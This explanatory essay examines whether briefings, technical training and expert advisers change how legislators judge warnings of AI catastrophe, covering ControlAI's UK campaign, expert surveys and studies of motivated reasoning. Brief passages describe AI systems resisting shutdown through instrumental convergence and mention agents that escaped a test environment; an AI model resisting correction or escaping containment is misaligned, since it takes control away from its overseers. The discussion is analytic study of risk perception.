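ControlAI asks the parliamentarians it briefs to sign a statement. García Martínez recalls that when its staff first showed the wording to a number of MPs and aides, all of them predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. Yet about one in three of the lawmakers she had met by May 2025 signed. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, the statement had 125 signatories. According to lgonza and the co-author, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in devolved legislatures.

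The MPs who made the failed prediction may have mistaken their colleagues' silence for disbelief, as the bystander effect would suggest.

A lawmaker can honestly sign the statement without believing that AI is likely to kill everyone or that superintelligence is coming soon. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whatever one thinks of the risk. They agree that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Finally, they ask the UK to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems.

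Signatories can also have several motives. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords and is leading the campaign, told Ahmed that companies were racing towards superintelligence despite admitting it could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development and relied entirely on American and Chinese models, and she wanted serious investment in British AI. A colleague who cared only about Britain's position in AI might have signed too.

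The share of people who sign after a meeting has risen, and by May 2026 it was about 48.5% of those who had not already supported the campaign. That rate would produce about 78 signatures from 160 meetings. So many of the 125, perhaps more than a third, signed by email or before their meeting started. A briefing from ControlAI cannot have persuaded them, though a briefed colleague might have.

The parliamentarians who agreed to meet ControlAI were probably more receptive than the rest, since they were willing to spend 45 minutes hearing about human extinction. García Martínez also started with those known to be interested in AI, and only later wrote to others without an introduction. The 125 signatories make up 8.9% of the UK's parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400, so ControlAI had met roughly one in nine. Even if a campaign won over half the people it met, it could have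 little effect on those it hadn't met.

ControlAI also had no control group of similar parliamentarians who weren't briefed. Some signatories might have come to the same view from the news. García Martínez herself says that sexualised deepfakes had led some parliamentarians to ask whether the law was adequate, and that the pace of AI development had made the subject feel immediate. Outsiders can check who signed, but nearly everything known about the meetings comes from ControlAI or its allies, so they can't check what changed the signatories' minds.

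Colleagues influenced MPs more as the campaign grew. García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to win, and the next 30 or 40 came steadily as she gave more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and MPs signed more readily because people they trusted already had. The case for danger was no stronger once 50 people had signed, but an MP ran less risk of looking foolish. Copying a well-informed colleague is often sensible, but it means that 125 signatures represent fewer than 125 independent judgements. Ahmed gave the total as "more than 125" at the end of July, so growth may have slowed after May, unless he was repeating an old figure.

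### Other British campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures was a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that ControlAI had recruited lawmakers about as fast as any of the others, with only about three full-time staff working on the UK's parliaments. They disclose a conflict of interest. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, ControlAI commented on a draft, and they end by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money.

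The table shows ControlAI and three of the other campaigns. The last column is the number of MPs divided by the length of the campaign, and excludes peers and members of devolved legislatures.

| Campaign | What lawmakers backed | Lawmakers | Time | Lawmakers a year | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | Statement on superintelligence | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | Climate and nature bill | 246 | 5½ years | 45 | 35 |
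| People's Pledge (2011) | Referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask (2005) | Motion for a climate law | 412 | 3½ years | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI looks less exceptional when one counts only MPs. It recruited them no faster than Zero Hour, a small climate group, and at less than half the rate of the People's Pledge. The claim about efficiency is also poorly supported. ControlAI recruited about 31 lawmakers a year per full-time lobbyist, while Zero Hour, which had one or two people lobbying, recruited between 22 and 45 per person.

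However, the other campaigns had big advantages. Before the People's Pledge began, polls showed that 61% of the public wanted an EU referendum, and Boris Johnson signed the pledge within ten days. Zero Hour started after Parliament had already adopted a net zero target. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and a subject that few MPs had thought about. It still recruited MPs as fast as Zero Hour did, which suggests that a briefer can often overcome unfamiliarity with AI. Unfamiliarity may even have helped, because most MPs had no position to defend and no party line to follow.

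Some supporters have done more than sign. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, an MP, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it when lgonza and a co-author finished their comparison in May. They accept that many campaigns win support but stall before changing the law, though the Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008.

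### Trials with a control group

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, measured the effect of briefings on legislators much more rigorously, although his subject was veterans' affairs. In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern in a state legislature in the American South and briefed about 75 legislators, each on four bills chosen at random from 16. He could then compare support for a bill between legislators he had briefed on it and those he had not. Each legislator received a short research report and about 15 minutes of discussion. Zelizer told Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that talking to 20 legislators persuaded about one of them to co-sponsor a bill.

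Zelizer's one in 20 and ControlAI's one in three measure different things. Zelizer counted only the extra support that his briefings caused, while ControlAI counts everyone who signed after a meeting, including anyone who would have signed without an explanation. ControlAI's true effect is therefore smaller than one in three, by an unknown amount.

Zelizer repeated the trial in 2016 to see whether legislators passed information on to each other. Legislators in that state shared offices in pairs, and he estimated that a briefing affected an officemate about 60% as much as the legislator who was briefed. This supports García Martínez's account of how her campaign spread. Any trial of AI briefings would also underestimate their effect, because MPs in the control group would hear about the subject from colleagues.

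*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), the doctoral thesis that came out of this work, reports that information raised support mainly by making legislators less uncertain, and that it had the most influence on bills they were already inclined to favour. If AI is similar, a briefing will persuade a legislator who already wants to regulate technology companies more than one who distrusts regulation, even if both understand it equally well.

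Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran a trial on AI policy. In late 2021, working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and invited them to a webinar. Some offices received expert information with a fact sheet, and others a story. The control group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied whether the emails stressed economic competition or ethics. One story was about rivalry between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

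Expert information and stories were about equally effective, raising engagement by 28% and 34% over the control group. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to stories. Emails with an ethical focus did as well as those with an economic focus, regardless of the legislator's party.

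The trial counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it, so it measured curiosity about AI rather than belief in any claim about it. An aide who thought the email was nonsense could still have clicked. The control group's link was also less interesting, since most people would rather read about a wrongful arrest than about a think tank. None of the examples the researchers describe involved catastrophe.

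Still, the trial gives some idea of who wants to learn about AI. Offices in states that had not yet passed an AI law were more likely to respond, which would make sense if the least informed were the most curious. But well-staffed legislatures responded much more than those that meet for only a few weeks a year, so the legislators who most need information may not have anyone free to read the email.

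Information can change what politicians do as well as what they click on. In the Brazilian experiment on tax reminder letters, Hjort and colleagues found that informing mayors made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters. A legislator who becomes worried about AI has to persuade a majority, whereas a mayor can send a letter without asking anyone.

### An audience at Harvard

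None of these trials measured, before and after an explanation, how likely people thought a catastrophe was. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports such measurements from an event at Harvard University in March 2026, though the audience did not come as policymakers. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

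About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. In each, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or permanently disempower humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. People who had heard little about the subject changed their answers most, with nine of 15 raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

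This could equally mean that explanation works best on people who know least, or that newcomers agree with whichever speaker they have just heard, in which case a sceptic might have moved them the other way. People who choose to spend an evening on AI and extinction are also very different from a typical legislature. Their median estimate was about 50% before anyone spoke, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Some may have given higher answers afterwards because they felt the event called for it. The survey took place on the same evening, so it cannot show whether the change lasted.

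### Worried staff with other priorities

In May and June 2023, an advocate named Akash, who was working with the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* reports that the staffers were curious and grateful, though Akash had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. They asked basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones. Even if explaining AI risk changes staffers' minds, it may not affect what they do.

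Many seemed worried about extinction. They were glad somebody was thinking about it but did not plan to work on it themselves or expect their member of Congress to. About a tenth of the offices were considering AI legislation. Akash identified only about four people, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help a bill advance.

Some of the worry may have been politeness, as Akash acknowledges. Akash also seldom stressed superintelligence or loss of control much, and usually mentioned them in a longer list of dangers, so staff who agreed that AI could threaten global security may have been thinking of terrorists using it. The account is more than three years old, and many more members have heard the warning since, especially after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

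Even so, these meetings are some evidence against the view that ignorance is the main obstacle. If only a lack of facts had held staff back, the ones who came to accept the danger should have started working on it. Many of them wanted a draft bill from Akash, who had not brought one.

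## Would technical training or expert staff change policymakers' judgement?

A 45-minute briefing can correct one or two mistaken beliefs about AI, and a computer science degree, or a full-time adviser who has one, should correct many more. If policymakers discount the danger of AI catastrophe because they don't understand the technology, politicians who do understand it should be clearly more worried than their colleagues.

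### Four members of Congress

Three of the most worried members of Congress have a technical background. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a physicist who first programmed neural networks in the 1990s. He said he became "much more worried" about AI over five years because he compares its development with evolution, which has produced many deceptive strategies in living things. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree from Stanford, has said AI could "destroy the world, literally". Don Beyer, who began a master's in machine learning in his seventies, did not want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously".

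It is less clear whether Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a degree in AI, takes warnings of catastrophe seriously. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. He evidently thinks those models need rules, but that doesn't mean he expects the models to kill everyone. The analyst who reviewed every member's public statements did not count him among the 20 or so who seemed to take AGI seriously, though that list missed other members too.

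Four people are too few to show much. Even if they were a random sample of technically trained politicians, and Obernolte were unworried, the true share who worry about catastrophe could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. They aren't a random sample either, because an engineer in Congress who never mentions AI would go unnoticed. The three worried members are also all Democrats, so party could explain the difference as well as training does.

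It is also unclear whether training came before worry. Beyer may have enrolled because he was already worried about AI. Foster had understood neural networks for decades before he became much more worried, so something other than his training must have changed his mind. The analyst described eleven members as wholly or mostly convinced of the danger and credited only three with a technical background, so the other eight seem to have reached the same view without one.

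### What AI experts believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a larger sample, this time of AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the same AI safety fellowship as Field. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives five of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and each group's average rating.

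| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
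| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

The answers tended to form two clusters. People who saw AI as a tool without goals were more likely to think that its developers could switch it off and that the warnings were exaggerated. Those who saw advanced AI as an agent that would try to preserve itself were more likely to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. But the share who agreed that researchers should be concerned and the share who agreed that the risks are overstated add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

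Field also asked whether people knew some basic ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, an AI that manages a power grid and an AI that trades shares would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because neither could then achieve its goal, and to acquire computing power, because both could do more with it. They would have these intermediate goals even though nobody gave them either one. This idea supports the fear that a system might resist correction without any malice.

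Of the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name.

People who knew the least about AI safety research tended to be the least worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field infers that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

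That inference is weaker than it looks. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether people thought researchers should be concerned. Concern may also lead to familiarity, since worried people are more likely to read about safety and safety researchers study it for their job. Some respondents knew the idea without its name, because half expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation.

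Field's own experiment also gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and he could not show that any text had an effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so he would probably have missed a modest effect.

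A much larger survey suggests otherwise. The research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, according to its *FAQ*. Those who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the whole group. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Reading more about the danger may raise concern a little, but it doesn't seem to explain why some researchers are worried and others aren't.

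Many researchers believe that ignorance of AI makes people more worried about its risks rather than less. In the same survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Why researchers' answers range from 3% to 10%

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a figure that seems to contradict AI Impacts. In June and July 2024 they asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5.1%). Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

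The 3% leaves out some closely related answers. O'Donovan and colleagues put worries about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%) in separate categories. Together the four make up 10.4%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. She still concludes that such fears are a small part of what worries researchers.

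Most of the difference comes from the question asked. AI Impacts asked for a probability, using three randomly assigned versions of the question, and repeated the survey in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, summarises the latest results, which came out in September 2026.

| What researchers had to answer | Date | Result |
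|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 2023 | Median 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 2023 | Median 5% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 2023 | Median 10% |
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | December 2024 | Median 10% |
| The one thing that most worries you about AI | Mid-2024 | 3.4% named existential risk |

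A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, because misinformation is already happening. But a 10% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, far more than misinformation is likely to cause. Either researchers don't rank their worries by expected loss, or they don't quite believe the probabilities they give. Some may also have been thinking of a future in which humans permanently lose power but most survive, since the question covered that too.

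The third row of the table shows that experts make the same mistake as people who judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. AI can't be more likely to cause extinction through loss of human control than to cause extinction at all. Yet researchers who were asked the narrower question gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those asked the broader one. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The gap is unlikely to be chance, because it also appeared in 2022. Mentioning loss of control probably made a disaster easier to imagine.

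The format of the answer can matter far more. In a 2023 study by other researchers, people asked for a percentage gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results, because a researcher who thinks the chance is tiny but feels obliged to write a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. That reply is reasonable, but it would be better to test the "1 in X" format on AI researchers.

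Both surveys also have critics. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey hides how uncertain researchers are by asking for probabilities, and that a group focused on existential risk designed its questions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and regretted it, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions never specified how extinction would happen. AI Impacts, in turn, points to the 4% response rate of the O'Donovan survey, compared with 15% for its own in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were about 4% of those they invited. AI Impacts' rate fell to 10% in its latest round.

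All these answers predate the alarm of September 2026. In early October, the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the greatest risks came from how people would use it.

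A politician who came to think like a typical AI researcher would therefore not dismiss the risk of catastrophe, but she probably wouldn't make it her top priority, and might well start by regulating deepfakes instead.

### Building AI and studying the danger

Someone can know how to build AI without having studied the argument that it could cause a catastrophe. An engineer who improves a model that reads medical scans has to know about data and training methods, but doesn't have to consider whether a far more capable system would let people correct it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, compares this to the difference between a software developer and a cybersecurity expert. The safety researchers in Field's survey, in turn, knew slightly less than other experts about some standard machine learning techniques.

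People who have studied the danger closely give higher estimates. Before a summit on existential risk in February 2026, 59 leading figures in that field gave a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Some people who know both subjects give even higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He gave this estimate in an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative.

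People who study AI catastrophe may agree with the warnings because the argument convinces those who take the time to understand it. But few people spend years on an argument that first struck them as weak, so those who study the subject were probably more worried than average before they started. Their agreement is some evidence, but less than it would be if someone had picked them at random and made them study it.

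Even with more expertise, politicians would still have to choose between experts who disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI, which makes it hard to judge how well calibrated they are. The 272 specialists who rated the risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) roughly agreed about the typical harm but disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophic one.

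The type of training also matters. A master's course like Beyer's mostly teaches students how to make a system learn. To judge the warnings, a legislator would also need to know the argument about self-preservation and the best objections to it. Most of the experts in Field's survey could not have explained instrumental convergence to her.

### Where legislatures get their experts

Few legislators will ever earn a degree in AI, so most depend on someone else's knowledge. For more than two decades, Congress had its own source in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to explain new technologies to members. Committee chairs requested the studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The requesting committee received the full report, and every member could read a summary. The office wrote about 750 reports on subjects from acid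 rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. Some were quick reactions, while the most thorough cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Republicans under House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed the office in 1995 as part of a drive for smaller government. It then cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million, according to Transformer.

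Congress still has a research service, a budget office and an audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. In 2019 the audit agency set up a science and technology team to take over the old office's mission, and the team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

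Germany's parliament has kept its equivalent office, which published a study of generative AI six months after the launch of ChatGPT. Britain's technology department brings in people from industry for a year at a time, and the government has exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can compete for researchers. But the experts hired in these ways work for ministers rather than backbench MPs.

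US congressional offices often borrow experts instead. The Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress place technologists in Congress, and the Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science runs an older programme. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) describes joining that programme after 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she worked on machine learning for space exploration. She spent 2023–24 in Senator Mark Kelly's office, analysing AI bills, meeting companies and constituents, and training staff to use AI. Congress had about 90 openings for the association's 36 congressional fellows.

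Some fellowships depend on private donors or technology companies, and critics complain about their links to the industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for knowledge "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

Congress struggles to hire AI experts partly because many of the people who understand AI best work for companies that offer salaries and shares it can't match. Its aides have to respond quickly to a subject they may never have studied. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says staffers come to him with no instruction except that their boss "wants to do something on AI". If nobody in the office can answer a question, an aide can accept a company's offer of a free briefing. The company's experts may be honest, but they will spend more time on the facts that suit their employer.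 Hammond gives the example of the chipmaker Nvidia, which knows a great deal about chips and makes money from selling them abroad.

Congress could afford its own experts, but Kosar thinks few politicians want to argue for more staff because voters believe it already has too many. Hammond thinks the shortage of technical talent is worst on the political right, which could leave Republican offices more dependent on companies than Democratic offices are.

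### What advisers can change

Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, calls the Office of Technology Assessment "a resounding success". But the office's 750 reports don't show how many votes it changed. Similarly, Germany's early study shows that its experts work fast, but not that the study changed any votes in parliament. Members of Congress could see the office's work for more than 20 years and still closed it, so many of them evidently did not think they needed it.

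There is better evidence that independent information can influence politicians. In Adam Zelizer's trials, short briefings persuaded about one legislator in 20 to co-sponsor a bill. In a separate study, Brazilian mayors changed how they collected taxes after reading research. An adviser on staff could do more than a single briefing, but these studies dealt with veterans' benefits and letters to taxpayers, which are much less contentious than the risk of human extinction.

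Wagstaff's year as a Senate fellow shows both the influence an adviser can have and its limits. She helped develop a bipartisan bill to teach consumers what AI can and can't do, which Kelly and the Republican Mike Rounds introduced in July 2024. Supporters reintroduced it the following May as part of a wider bill on AI education. But the bill was about consumers who trust chatbots too much, not about catastrophe. Kelly was among the senators alarmed by Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, two years after Wagstaff left, and nobody can tell whether her time there contributed to that alarm.

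Advisers are most useful for checking claims, because a senator without their help may believe whoever spoke to him last. If a company tells him that its engineers can always shut a model down, an adviser can mention the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment and ask what the company's own tests found. If a campaigner says that scientists expect extinction, the adviser can explain that the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10%, and that few named it as their main worry.

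But a senator who hires one adviser gets that person's opinions along with the expertise. If he picked at random from the people in Field's survey, there would be a 43% chance of getting someone who thinks catastrophic risks are generally overstated. He is more likely to choose someone whose views he already likes. An office that answers to both parties, as the Office of Technology Assessment did, makes it harder to select experts for their views.

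Even a perfect adviser could not tell a senator how much risk to accept. Suppose an adviser convinces two senators, who understand the technology equally well, that advanced AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. One may think no benefit could justify an expected loss of 80 million lives. The other may accept the risk because he expects AI to cure diseases, or because he thinks China will build it anyway and be less careful.

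## How does political conflict change the way a warning is heard?

A senator with a good adviser can find out whether a warning about AI is plausible, but he may care more about whose side it helps. In that case, knowing more might not make him fairer, because he could use his knowledge to find faults in warnings that help his opponents and overlook the same faults in reassurances that help his own party.

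### Arguments as soldiers

Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* compares political argument to war. Once people know which side they are on, he writes, they feel obliged to support every argument for it and attack every argument that seems to help the enemy, because doing anything else would feel like betraying their own side. Suppose a senator opposes a bill to license AI developers but thinks one of the arguments for it is sound. If she says so, her allies will hear it as support for the bill, so she has a reason to keep quiet or to persuade herself that the argument is flawed.

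Yudkowsky traces the habit of defending one's political side to prehistory, when he says being on the wrong side of an argument could get a person killed. He offers no evidence for this, just as he offered none for his prehistoric explanation of inferential distance. He advises people who write about reasoning to avoid examples from current politics, because readers start defending their party and lose track of the point. If they need a political example, he suggests a historical one, such as Louis XVI.

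Yudkowsky says in the essay that scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work can stop doing so once an issue has two sides. Researchers can test this claim on politicians, who, if Yudkowsky is right, should judge evidence reasonably well on subjects that the parties don't fight over and badly on subjects that they do.

### Mistake theory and conflict theory

*Conflict Vs. Mistake*, a 2018 post by Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes two views of why people disagree about politics. Mistake theorists think that people disagree mainly because some of them are wrong. They see politicians as doctors arguing over a country's diagnosis, so they value evidence and open debate. Conflict theorists think that people disagree because their interests are opposed. They see politics as a war between groups, so they care most about who has power, and they tend to suspect that a clever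 argument is meant to protect someone.

In Alexander's own example, a conflict theorist complains that whenever anyone proposes taking a little money from the rich to feed the poor, a hired expert warns of catastrophe, with a slide show claiming to prove that the plan would set off the Yellowstone supervolcano.

Politicians can hear a warning about AI either way. In autumn 2026, heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The table shows how a legislator might treat the call for a slowdown under each theory.

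| | As a forecast to check | As a move that helps someone |
|---|---|---|
| First question | How likely are people to lose control of AI? | Who gains if development slows down? |
| Useful evidence | Test results, past incidents, the forecasters' records | Who pays the speakers, who their allies are, what they wanted before |
| Trump's objection | An estimate of how fast Chinese developers would catch up | A sign of whose interests he puts first |
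| Response | Revise one's own estimate of the danger | Support or resist the slowdown, depending on one's side |

A conflict theorist does not have to think the speaker is lying. *This doesn’t work. People see through it* describes a dispute over a question Richard Dawkins asked, which some critics said did harm whether or not he meant it to. A legislator could likewise believe that an AI researcher is sincere but still oppose him because his warning helps the other party.

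Each theory fits part of the dispute over AI. Mistake theory fits the disagreement about how likely extinction is, since extinction would kill the members of every party, hardly anyone has an interest in it, and people who disagree about the odds can't all be right. But a slowdown would hurt some people far more than others, and no experiment on an AI system can settle who ought to bear the losses. People with opposed interests can also make mistakes. One of Alexander's readers, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), argued that rivals usually do best by negotiating, so escalating the fight is itself an error. If the American and Chinese governments both feared losing control of AI, racing each other would be an error of that kind.

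Alexander admitted in the same post that he had exaggerated both theories and that everyone combines them. He later called simple versions of conflict theory clearly wrong in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, but did not conclude that simple mistake theory must be right.

### Danish councillors and an unwelcome table

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already favours. It is hard to prove outside a laboratory, because two politicians who disagree about a report may both have read it correctly. In November 2014, political scientists avoided this problem with an online survey that gave Danish city councillors tables of figures with only one correct reading. They invited all 2,445 of the country's councillors, and 954 took part.

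In the survey, councillors first said whether they preferred public bodies or private companies to run public services, which Danish parties have argued about for decades. Later, some of them saw how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two schools, and were asked which school did better. One school had satisfied 84% of parents and the other 75%, but councillors had to work out these percentages themselves. For example, 84 satisfied parents out of 100 is a better result than 150 out of 200, although 150 is the larger number. Other councillors saw similar figures for companies and public bodies that maintain roads.

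Some tables called the two suppliers A and B. Between 73% and 77% of the councillors who saw these found the right answer, and their views on privatisation made no significant difference. Other tables said which supplier was public and which was private. The councillors whose views best fitted the right answer on these tables found it 84% to 98% of the time, depending on the table, while those whose views clashed with it most found it only 38% to 61% of the time. The lowest of these rates is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

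The labels therefore distorted answers in both directions. Councillors did better than the 73–77% when they liked the right answer, so some of them were right only because the table happened to support their views.

The effect was statistically clear in three of the four comparisons and appeared even for road maintenance, which few people feel strongly about. Two years later, the researchers gave the same survey to 1,006 Danish citizens, who were biased about schools but showed no clear bias about roads. But the overall difference between citizens and politicians was small enough to be due to chance.

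The survey asked councillors to judge only from the figures in front of them. Without that instruction, a councillor who knows from experience that the private schools in her town are poor might reasonably give one table little weight. The researchers had told everyone that the figures were fictitious, so councillors lost nothing by getting them wrong, and some may have used the question to express an opinion. They might take more care with a real budget.

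The same councillors then compared two providers of rehabilitation for injured patients, one public and one private. Each saw results for one, three or five kinds of injury. The better provider succeeded in about 83% of cases and the worse one in about 75%, whatever the injury. The researchers expected more evidence to make the right answer harder to deny.

Instead, attitudes mattered more when councillors had more figures. When the private provider was better, the gap in accuracy between the councillors who most and least welcomed that result grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public provider was better, but that increase could be due to chance. Most of the change came from councillors who liked the answer. Their accuracy rose from about 77% to 92%, while the accuracy of those who disliked it hardly changed.

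The extra evidence didn't clearly mislead anyone, but it helped only the people who already agreed with it. Adam Zelizer similarly found that information influenced American state legislators most on bills they already leaned towards. A campaigner who responds to a sceptical senator with more studies may only make her existing supporters more certain.

### Having to give reasons

Politicians have to explain themselves to voters, reporters and each other. Many psychologists think this should make them reason better, because people usually think harder when they know they must defend an answer. Christensen and Moynihan tested this with 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 citizens, using satisfaction figures for two suppliers of care for the elderly. They surveyed the councillors in the same weeks of 2014 as the earlier experiments, so the two studies probably share many councillors and are not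 fully independent.

Some participants were told beforehand that they would have to write an argument for their choice that they could discuss with someone who thought the other supplier was better. The table gives estimates of how often people found the right answer, for those whose views fitted it best and those whose views clashed with it most.

| | Welcome answer | Unwelcome answer | Gap in percentage points |
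|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no reasons required | 92% | 57% | 35 |
| Politicians, reasons required | 98% | 44% | 54 |
| Citizens, no reasons required | 83% | 32% | 51 |
| Citizens, reasons required | 81% | 47% | 34 |

Having to give reasons made politicians more biased and citizens less so. The decrease among citizens could just about be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses is unlikely to be. Politicians handled unwelcome figures at least as well as citizens when neither group had to give reasons, and about as badly as citizens when both did.

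In a separate experiment in 2016, 718 councillors clicked on boxes to reveal information about two schools. Those who had to give reasons spent 29 seconds looking at the information, compared with 24 seconds for the others. If having to give reasons also made councillors try harder in the first experiment, they may have used the extra effort to defend their views.

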